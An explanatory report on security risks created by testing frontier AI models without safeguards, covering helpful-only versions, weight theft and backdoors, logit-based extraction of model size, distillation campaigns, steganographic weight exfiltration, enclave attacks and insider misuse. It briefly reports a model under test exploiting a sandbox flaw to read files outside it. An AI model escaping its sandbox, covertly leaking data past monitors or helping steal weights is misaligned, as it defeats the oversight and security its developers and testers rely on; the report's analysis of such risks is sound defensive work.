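# Security and Misuse Risks Created by Testing Frontier AI Models

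## Why models are tested without their safeguards

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, it usually tries to find out how much damage malicious users could do with it. The company's staff and outside testers test the model in biology, chemistry, computer intrusion and other fields, often with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with harm: training that makes it refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, account checks, and monitoring. Testing without them creates its own risks. Someone may steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which would let them run a copy. A tester may misuse their access. The test records may contain dangerous instructions, and the model may get out of the test environment and damage real systems.

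### Dangerous-capability evaluations and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some are exams, such as a set of 322 questions about virology experiments from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. Virologists who took the test averaged 22%. OpenAI's Astra model scored 56%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Other evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, such as designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. In others, people work through a weapons scenario with the model, and experts judge how much it helped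 them, which evaluators call uplift.

Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for its *System Card* (2026) in-house and also used panels of outside specialists in biological and chemical defence. The card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside experts tried their own biological scenarios on a model and scored the help they got. Third-party evaluators, which are independent of the developer, use their own methods. They include SecureBio and METR, which studies how far models can work on their own. Governments also have testing institutes, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). By May 2026 US CAISI had completed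 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

### Taking the safeguards off

Late in training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, so refusal can't simply be turned off afterwards. The developer has to supply a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing the harmful ones. A copy from before the refusal training won't always be available. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case they have to build the helpful-only version deliberately. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1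 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Bowen and colleagues also found that models kept refusing in cybersecurity tests that Meta reported in 2024 as "without guardrails".

Filters are separate programs that scan a prompt before the model receives it and an answer before the user does. A developer can turn them off for a tester, as OpenAI did when SecureBio examined its model GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, but the model itself may still refuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for launch, with its biology filters off but its refusal training intact, refused outright to design DNA sequences that evade screening. The helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", attempted the same task and set a new high score. A tester with only the first version could not have measured that capability.

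Developers raise the request limits on testers' accounts so that testers can collect enough answers for a statistically sound result. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers ask each question many times, and a cap on requests can leave them with too few answers. Developers may also monitor testers less closely. OpenAI offers some evaluators zero-data retention, which means it keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers.

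Testers can go further and fine-tune the model, giving it a little more training on examples they choose. This can undo refusals and bring out abilities that no prompt had reached. Tests should match what a capable misuser could do, and European rules now call for this sort of effort. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a code for makers of general-purpose AI, counts versions with "limited or no" safeguards as part of the model whose risk a company must assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of what the code has evaluators adjust: rate limits, fine-tuning, tools, and the computing time a model gets for each answer.

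### What a guarded test misses

A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero on a test, so a model that can explain how to do something dangerous but refuses looks the same as one that can't.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how much refusals can change a test's result. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge that someone making a biological threat would need, and OpenAI treats 80%, the score of an expert consensus, as its warning line. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the warning line. On OpenAI's three other tests of laboratory troubleshooting, the same adjustment moved the scores by between 4 and 15 points and did not change any of the verdicts. Refusals therefore do not always hide something important, but nobody can tell from the raw score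 when they do.

OpenAI's adjusted score is an upper bound, since Astra may not have known the answers it withheld. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. On SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI's method gave Astra 63%, while SecureBio got 58% when it tested a pre-release version. Evaluators can narrow such a gap only by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

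An ability that a model's refusals keep from the public still matters because refusals fail. Bowen and colleagues list the ways around them: jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals; fine-tuning services that let customers retrain a model; and theft of the weights by outsiders or staff. Even without a skilled attacker, the protection can be inconsistent. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguarded model on a set of high-risk biology prompts. It refused 66% of them, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

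Bowen and colleagues conclude that companies should test models both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"), and report both results. The first test estimates the worst case, and the second shows what an ordinary user, or a not very persistent attacker, would get. Their recommendations depend on the combination of results. In the table, an API is an interface through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers.

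| | Guarded version refuses reliably | Guarded version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to offer through an API, or even to publish the weights | Possibly safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Possibly safe through a restricted API, with the weights well protected | No release before the safeguards improve |

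They tried the scheme on four models. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the safeguarded models answered nearly all of them. They then had a model rewrite these as open-ended requests of the kind a weapon-maker might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them alike, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half. These numbers deserve little weight, because 10–15% of 39 requests is only about four to six answers. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, describes their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance as arbitrary.

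Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should guide preparation for worse cases and for later models, as well as show whether the current model is safe. They are responding to a reasonable objection that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so it can stop testing once it shows either that the model without safeguards lacks the dangerous ability or that the model with safeguards reliably refuses. Their response is stronger now that OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their leading models, as a precaution, as able to give real help towards known biological weapons. A company in that position can no longer argue that its model lacks the ability. It is relying on its safeguards, and it needs to test the model without them to know how much depends on them.

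In early 2025, few companies reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Of the developers that Bowen and colleagues surveyed, only OpenAI did so in detail, for o1. Anthropic reported results only for a "low-refusal" version, a term it did not define, while Google reported results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Meta disclosed its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in a single sentence, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation. Outside testers, including government institutes, mostly had access to models with safeguards.

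OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted much of what the paper asked for. The Astra card gives raw and adjusted scores, helpful-only results on the harder biology tests, and separate results on refusals and jailbreaks. Anthropic now says it used a helpful-only version because several tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", and it reports how the finished model handles harmful requests. Outside testers' access has changed too. SecureBio received helpful-only versions of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and NIST says developers "frequently provide" the American centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), would make it a minimum requirement to state which safeguards were active in each evaluation.

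Versions without safeguards do not always score higher, because refusal training hides a model's ability only on tasks it would refuse. On one of OpenAI's new tests, which asks a model to predict how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35.

### How far into the model a tester can see

How much of a model's inner workings a tester can see is separate from whether its safeguards are on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this visibility into three levels.

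With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the model's responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Asking a helpful-only model virology questions with the filters off is still black-box testing, however dangerous the answers are.

Grey-box access also gives testers a limited ability to see or adjust the model's internals. For example, a tester might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities show directly how likely the model is to choose the right answer, which a black-box tester has to estimate by asking the question many times. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning the model on the tester's own data.

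White-box access is full access to a model's internals. A tester could, for example, look for the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal, suppress it, and see what the model then answers. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box tests to give the most accurate results but also to pose the greatest security risk. Their scale of access levels, AL1 to AL3, combines the depth of access with the amount of information a tester receives.

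### One biology test, from request to report

Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks and asks an outside biology group to test it. (The group is imaginary, but its procedure resembles SecureBio's.) The two sides sign a contract and a non-disclosure agreement. The company's engineers then train a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse requests, and load it onto servers the testers can access. Stealing this version's weights would make misuse easier than stealing the ordinary model's, because the thief would not have to remove the refusals first.

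Next the company opens accounts for six of the group's staff, turns off the biology filters for them and raises their request limits. The model can now be misused through any of these accounts. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model in carrying out a cyberattack. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's password could do the same.

The group begins with its exam questions, asking each one ten times and comparing the two versions with each other and with human experts. It then sets longer tasks, giving the model several hours to design a protein or rebuild a published piece of biology software. The model works with programming tools in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. During these tasks, the model's own actions can cause harm. In outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners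 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. OpenAI imposed stricter controls on its training and evaluations after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

Finally, two virologists question the helpful-only version by hand for several days, and the group writes its report. By then the group has thousands of transcripts, which record prompts, reasoning, tool use and answers. These transcripts are also a security risk, because the most informative ones are those in which the model succeeded. A transcript of a successful attempt to evade DNA screening is close to a set of instructions for doing it. The group sends its findings to the company, which checks the public version for confidential material and errors before publication.

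At each of these steps, the company could have chosen a safer option, such as keeping the filters on, sending only the launch version, or withholding the tools, but it would have learned less. Testers learn the most about the worst case when they have the access an attacker would have after beating every safeguard, which means they hold what an attacker wants. Anthropic's release decisions suggest how valuable that access is. In June 2026, Anthropic offered the version of Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted only to a small number of trusted partners.

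Some methods ease the dilemma but give less precise results. Bowen and colleagues' bland chemistry questions needed no helpful-only model, but they measured knowledge, not the ability to complete a task. Counting refusals as successes doesn't require a helpful-only model either, but for Astra it left a range of 63% to 90%, which included the warning line. Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical controls can probably contain the risks of fuller access. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building helpful-only versions outside the usual training process may add to a company's security risks, and they respond with one sentence recommending robust security and restricted access.

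## How testing can expose a model's weights and design

Most outside testers have only black-box access, so they never hold a model's weights. Some tests need more access, which could let a careless or dishonest tester copy the weights, alter them, or work out how the developer designed the model. Even with black-box access, a tester can use the model's answers to train an imitation.

### Copying the weights

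A model's weights are stored in ordinary files. A tester with full white-box access may receive these files directly, and one who can run code on the machine that holds them may find a way to read them. Developers can also expose them by mistake. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists misconfigured cloud storage among the risks of giving evaluators access to a model's internals.

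The clearest public example of weights leaking through researchers' access is Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. On 24 February, Meta offered the model to researchers at universities, government agencies and other organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Approved applicants could download the weights. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted the model to the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another. Copies soon appeared on the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes users already adapting the model to cheaper hardware, with the version with 65 billion parameters (individual weights) running on a single data-centre chip and a 13-billion version running on a laptop.

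In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that its protections seemed minimal and that it should have known the model would spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In the same letter, they asked whether the company had considered offering researchers an API or a sandbox instead, either of which would have kept the files on Meta's machines.

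Meta chose to give researchers LLaMA's files, and it did so for general research rather than a dangerous-capability evaluation. The leak is therefore a poor guide to the risk from testers who only query a hosted model. It does show that an application form and a licence prevented a leak for only one week. For closed models, theft by a tester is so far a theoretical risk. Hurel and colleagues draw many of their examples from settings other than third-party evaluation and warn that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. They also note that companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

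### Altering the model

A tester can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights by uploading training examples to the developer's server, which then updates the weights. A malicious tester could use this access to train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. Unlike a jailbreak, which lasts for one conversation, a backdoor stays in the weights and affects everyone who later uses them. Hurel and colleagues rate write access, which includes fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights, as the most dangerous kind in their matrix of access types and risks.

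The damage a backdoor could do depends on where the altered copy goes. If the tester works on a separate copy and the developer deletes it after the test, the backdoor disappears with it. The backdoor becomes dangerous if the developer builds its release from that copy, or if someone steals it. Hurel and colleagues recommend keeping fine-tuning inside a sandbox. Their real-world example of tampering is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, and it did not involve test access. Its maker said he had fine-tuned an openly available model on data about malware.

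Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may also discover ways around those filters, and these methods could leak and help an attacker even if the altered weights never leak.

### Inferring the design from token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities that grey-box testers receive can reveal how large the model is.

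Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how. Just before a model scores the next token, it holds the result of its calculations as a list of *h* numbers. This *h* is the hidden dimension, a measure of the model's width. The final layer multiplies the list by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** × (list of *h* numbers)

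The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, *h*. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has an *h* of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

If *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every prompt would produce a list of five scores, and each list would be a weighted sum of the same two columns of **W**. After seeing two lists that were not multiples of each other, an attacker could build any other list from them. With a real model, the attacker collects lists until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists, which is the rank of the matrix they form, equals *h*.

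Rounding errors blur this result, so the researchers calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looked for the point where they dropped sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. The method's estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

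Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the token that normally ranked first, and corrected for the bias. They repeated this across the vocabulary to rebuild the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct hidden dimension of each.

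| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the final layer, but only as **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, which cannot be determined from the scores alone. They saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the others, where the calculations are non-linear. Recovering this layer is far from stealing a whole model. In a trillion-parameter model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would have about 0.8 billion parameters, less than 0.1% of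 the total.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences, including one that would stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same request, making the attack about ten times as expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have since gone further by no longer accepting biases and revealing only the log-probability of the token the model chose.

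This made the attack harder and less exact. Ellis and colleagues use odd prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and emoji, that make a model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They repeat each prompt until the same tokens have appeared for every prompt, which gives them a complete grid of log-probabilities. They then apply the same kind of rank analysis to this grid, and estimate the number of layers from how long the model takes to begin answering. On 32 open models, their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average and exactly right four times. For models with at least three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as a large test of 100 million tokens.

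An API that hides probabilities can still leak a model's scores if it accepts biases. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) exploit the rounding that occurs when a computer adds a bias to a score. Under their assumptions about the arithmetic, they can recover a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 queries by watching only which token the model picks. They also describe how to fix the new part of this leak by subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias.

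These restrictions apply to ordinary customers. A grey-box tester who receives the full set of token probabilities has the information that providers withhold from customers, so the cheap 2024 method works again. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of grey-box access. The method can reveal a model's size, which matters to a company that keeps it secret from competitors, but it doesn't produce a working copy of the model.

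### Training an imitation on the answers

Distillation means training one model, usually a weaker one, on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it to someone else's model with only black-box access. The resulting model only approximates the original, but the competitor can gain abilities faster and more cheaply than by developing them alone. The new model is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

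Distillation is the best documented of these losses. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced examples of reasoning to train on. Other prompts had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

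US security agencies made wider accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Anthropic's own account is more specific and cites evidence from network addresses, request records and other companies. However, Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, and it uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

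The campaigns that Anthropic describes ran through customer accounts and resellers, not through testers. A tester's account would suit an imitator better, since it can have higher request limits, no filters and access to the model's full reasoning. With a helpful-only model, the imitator could also collect answers that no customer can get. One test might yield a useful amount of data. At an assumed average of 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 150 million tokens, not many more than in a large test.

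The usual defences against distillation work poorly when a tester is dishonest. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts about a narrow subject, but honest evaluators send those too. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, but this would ruin a test. Companies therefore have to rely mostly on contracts and supervision. Hurel and colleagues propose banning testers by contract from logging answers for distillation, and reviewing their query patterns.

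### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights are much larger than most test results, so a developer can limit outgoing data enough to block the weights while still letting results through. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It designed these protections against non-state attackers.

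A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. A test that produces 100 million tokens, at about four bytes per token, generates 0.4 GB of text. If the developer caps all outgoing data from the test at 10 GB, there is room for 25 times the test's output, but a thief could take at most 1% of the weights. Even if compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 500 GB.

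The table applies the same cap to other kinds of data. It assumes a hidden dimension of 8,192, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, four bytes per token or score, two bytes per internal value, and 1,000 tokens per exchange.

| Data leaving the test | Approximate size | Fits under a 10 GB cap? |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 GB | No |
| Text of a 100-million-token test | 0.4 GB | Yes |
| Scores needed to find the hidden dimension | 0.3 GB | Yes |
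| Scores needed to recover the final layer, up to an unknown matrix | 3.3 GB | Yes |
| Answers on the scale of DeepSeek's campaign | 0.6 GB | Yes |
| Answers on the scale of MiniMax's campaign | 52 GB | No |
| Internal activity of one layer during the whole test | 1,600 GB | No |

The cap therefore does little to prevent design inference or a small distillation campaign, because both use the kind of data that a test is supposed to produce. It also hinders some honest white-box work, because a tester studying the model's internal activity can't take the raw numbers away and has to analyse them where they are.

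The cap has to limit the total data sent out over the whole test. If it allowed 10 GB a day, a thief could finish copying the weights in 100 days unless someone noticed. Developers can set a much tighter limit on a test environment than on the servers that answer the public, because only a few people use it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of five levels of weight protection defined by the research organisation RAND, calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if other defences fail. To save bandwidth, the standard suggests discarding the model's reasoning and sending out only the final answer. This would deprive testers of useful evidence, since the reasoning can show whether a model lacked an ability or was holding back.

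An attacker who controls the server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for instance by choosing between two equally plausible words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines limits on outgoing data with checks on whether the model would have produced the answers. It also recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request.

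*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that operators can repeat after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. In trials on four models, it quickly detected attackers who did not know the seed, the starting value for the model's random choices between words. Some attackers who knew the seed went undetected for 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, a model evaluation that generates 100 million tokens could leak about 375 kilobytes, which is a negligible part of the weights but enough to hold a set of passwords or encryption keys.

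### Running the analysis beside the weights

White-box testers can work on a model's weights without receiving them. For example, a tester who wants to suppress the internal activity behind refusals can send a set of prompts and name the operation through a structured interface. The developer's server checks that the operation is on a permitted list, runs it, and returns the model's new answers or a summary of its activity. Charnock and colleagues recommend such interfaces because they allow some grey-box and white-box methods without direct access to the weights.

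The developer has to build these operations in advance, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to set up such safeguards. A tester who thinks of a new method partway through may have to wait for someone to add it. The tester also has to trust that the server ran the right operation on the right model. The developer must limit the numbers the server returns, since enough raw scores would reveal the model's hidden dimension.

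A secure enclave reduces the need for trust on both sides. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. Before either side sends anything secret, it checks what the enclave is running, a procedure known as remote attestation:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will load the model, run the test and release only certain results.
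2. The enclave loads the program. The processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the tester sends the key that decrypts the questions.
5. The program runs the test and releases the results. The tester never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions.

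Attestation proves which program is running, but it can't prove that the program is harmless. If the agreed code contains a flaw that prints the weights, the enclave will still run it, so both sides need to review the code. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools like these need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

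Since 2025, researchers have found cheap ways to break enclaves. In the Battering RAM attack, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham placed a roughly $50 device between a server's processor and its DDR4 memory, an older type, and defeated enclave protections from both Intel and AMD. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 and needs less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted keys used for attestation, so a machine with no protection could pass the check in step 3. They also showed that the attack undermines the confidential-computing system on Nvidia's AI chips.

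Both attacks require physical access to the server, so the risk depends on who hosts the test. A developer hosting the enclave could attack it to read the tester's questions, but it already has the weights. A tester hosting the enclave could use the same attack to steal the weights. Keeping the server with the developer therefore protects the weights better but leaves the tester's secrets more exposed.

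Testers who need to explore a model freely can work in a no-export environment, which Hurel and colleagues list alongside enclaves as a protection against theft. The testers bring in their tools and questions and run their analyses on the developer's machines, but they cannot copy files out. At the end, a reviewer inspects their results and decides what they can take out. The developer can add measures that Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices.

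Moving tools in and waiting for a reviewer takes time that testers often don't have. UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arrangement can also weaken the test's independence. If the reviewer works for the developer, the developer can hold back an unwelcome finding by claiming it is too sensitive to release. The two sides can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on what the reviewer may remove and who settles disputes.

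## Misuse by insiders and through stolen or forgotten accounts

Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need its weights if they can log in to a version that never refuses. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines insider risk as the harm people can do by misusing access they are authorised to have. During a dangerous-capability evaluation, both the developer's employees and the outside evaluators have authorised access. An intruder may also get in with an evaluator's stolen password, and an account may keep working after the evaluation ends. More secure logins can help keep out intruders with stolen passwords, but dishonest employees already have access, so guarding against them takes other measures, such as background checks.

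### Employees of the developer

Employees can use a new model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a company trial in which some people worked on a virology protocol with the help of a helpful-only version, while others used an older model or no AI. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

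A customer who asks for help with a pathogen has to get past refusals and filters, and may lose their account for trying. An employee with a helpful-only model faces none of these obstacles unless the company monitors its own staff. Delaney and colleagues think that helpful-only models substantially increase the potential for misuse. They want developers to tell regulators how much more their internal models can do than public ones, how they vet staff, and how many people have each level of access. They recommend putting this information in a confidential annex, because a public description of the defences could guide a malicious insider.

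Companies usually look for dishonest insiders with software that learns how each account normally behaves and flags unusual activity. They also use data-loss prevention tools, which watch for confidential files leaving the company. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024) lists both among standard practices. These tools might catch an advertising engineer who starts asking a helpful-only model about viruses. But a biology tester asks about viruses all day, so a reviewer would have to look for details that the test doesn't need, such as questions about getting an order past a particular supplier, or for answers being sent to a private account.

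The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, did not arise from model evaluation, but it shows that an insider can take material for months. Ding joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the data centres where Google trains large AI models to his personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

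US authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret counts (Reuters (2026), *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities belonging to the Chinese investment group MiraclePlus. Ding is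 appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, since prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a Chinese company was courting him. The trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in a phrase from Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the uploads went on for about eleven months. An insider misusing a helpful-only model would have to take much less, since a dangerous answer might fit on a page and could be copied by hand.

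### Outside evaluators and contractors

Outside evaluators usually have access to fewer models than employees, and for less time, but a helpful-only version gives them the same help. The developer also knows less about these evaluators, because it did not hire them and may not manage their computers. If it has agreed to zero-data retention, only the evaluators' own organisation can check what they asked the model.

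Reviewers can compare an evaluation's session logs with its plan. A tester assigned to ask about laboratory technique, for example, has no reason to ask how to break into a hospital's network. The comparison works less well for experts who question a model by hand, because they are supposed to follow up unexpected answers. Someone with the same expertise has to read those sessions, preferably a colleague who did not take part. Hurel and colleagues' review of threats contains no example of an evaluator misusing a model this way.

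The nearest public case involves a contractor. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to a limited number of companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed where the model was, with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

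Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group's members had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings.

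The group used the model on someone else's servers, and although some headlines said "leaked", none of these reports describes a theft of weights or calls the model helpful-only. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, not so that evaluators could measure its dangers. But the weakness would matter just as much in an evaluation. If guessing the model's location was enough to get in, the system may not have been checking whether the contractor's account had permission to use that model. The group still had access two weeks after getting in, when the story appeared.

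### Intruders with an evaluator's credentials

An intruder who steals an evaluator's credentials can do whatever the evaluator's account allows, including sending requests that filters would block for a customer. The intruder has signed no contract, and the developer may not know who they are. But intruders have to imitate the account's owner, which gives monitoring software more signs to look for, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or device, unusual working hours, or simultaneous sessions from distant places.

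The theft of tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company, shows how such an attack can unfold, although it had nothing to do with model evaluation. Salesloft's product Drift runs chatbots on business websites, and many of those businesses had connected it to the customer records they keep with another company, Salesforce. Drift reached those records with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a person logging in each time.

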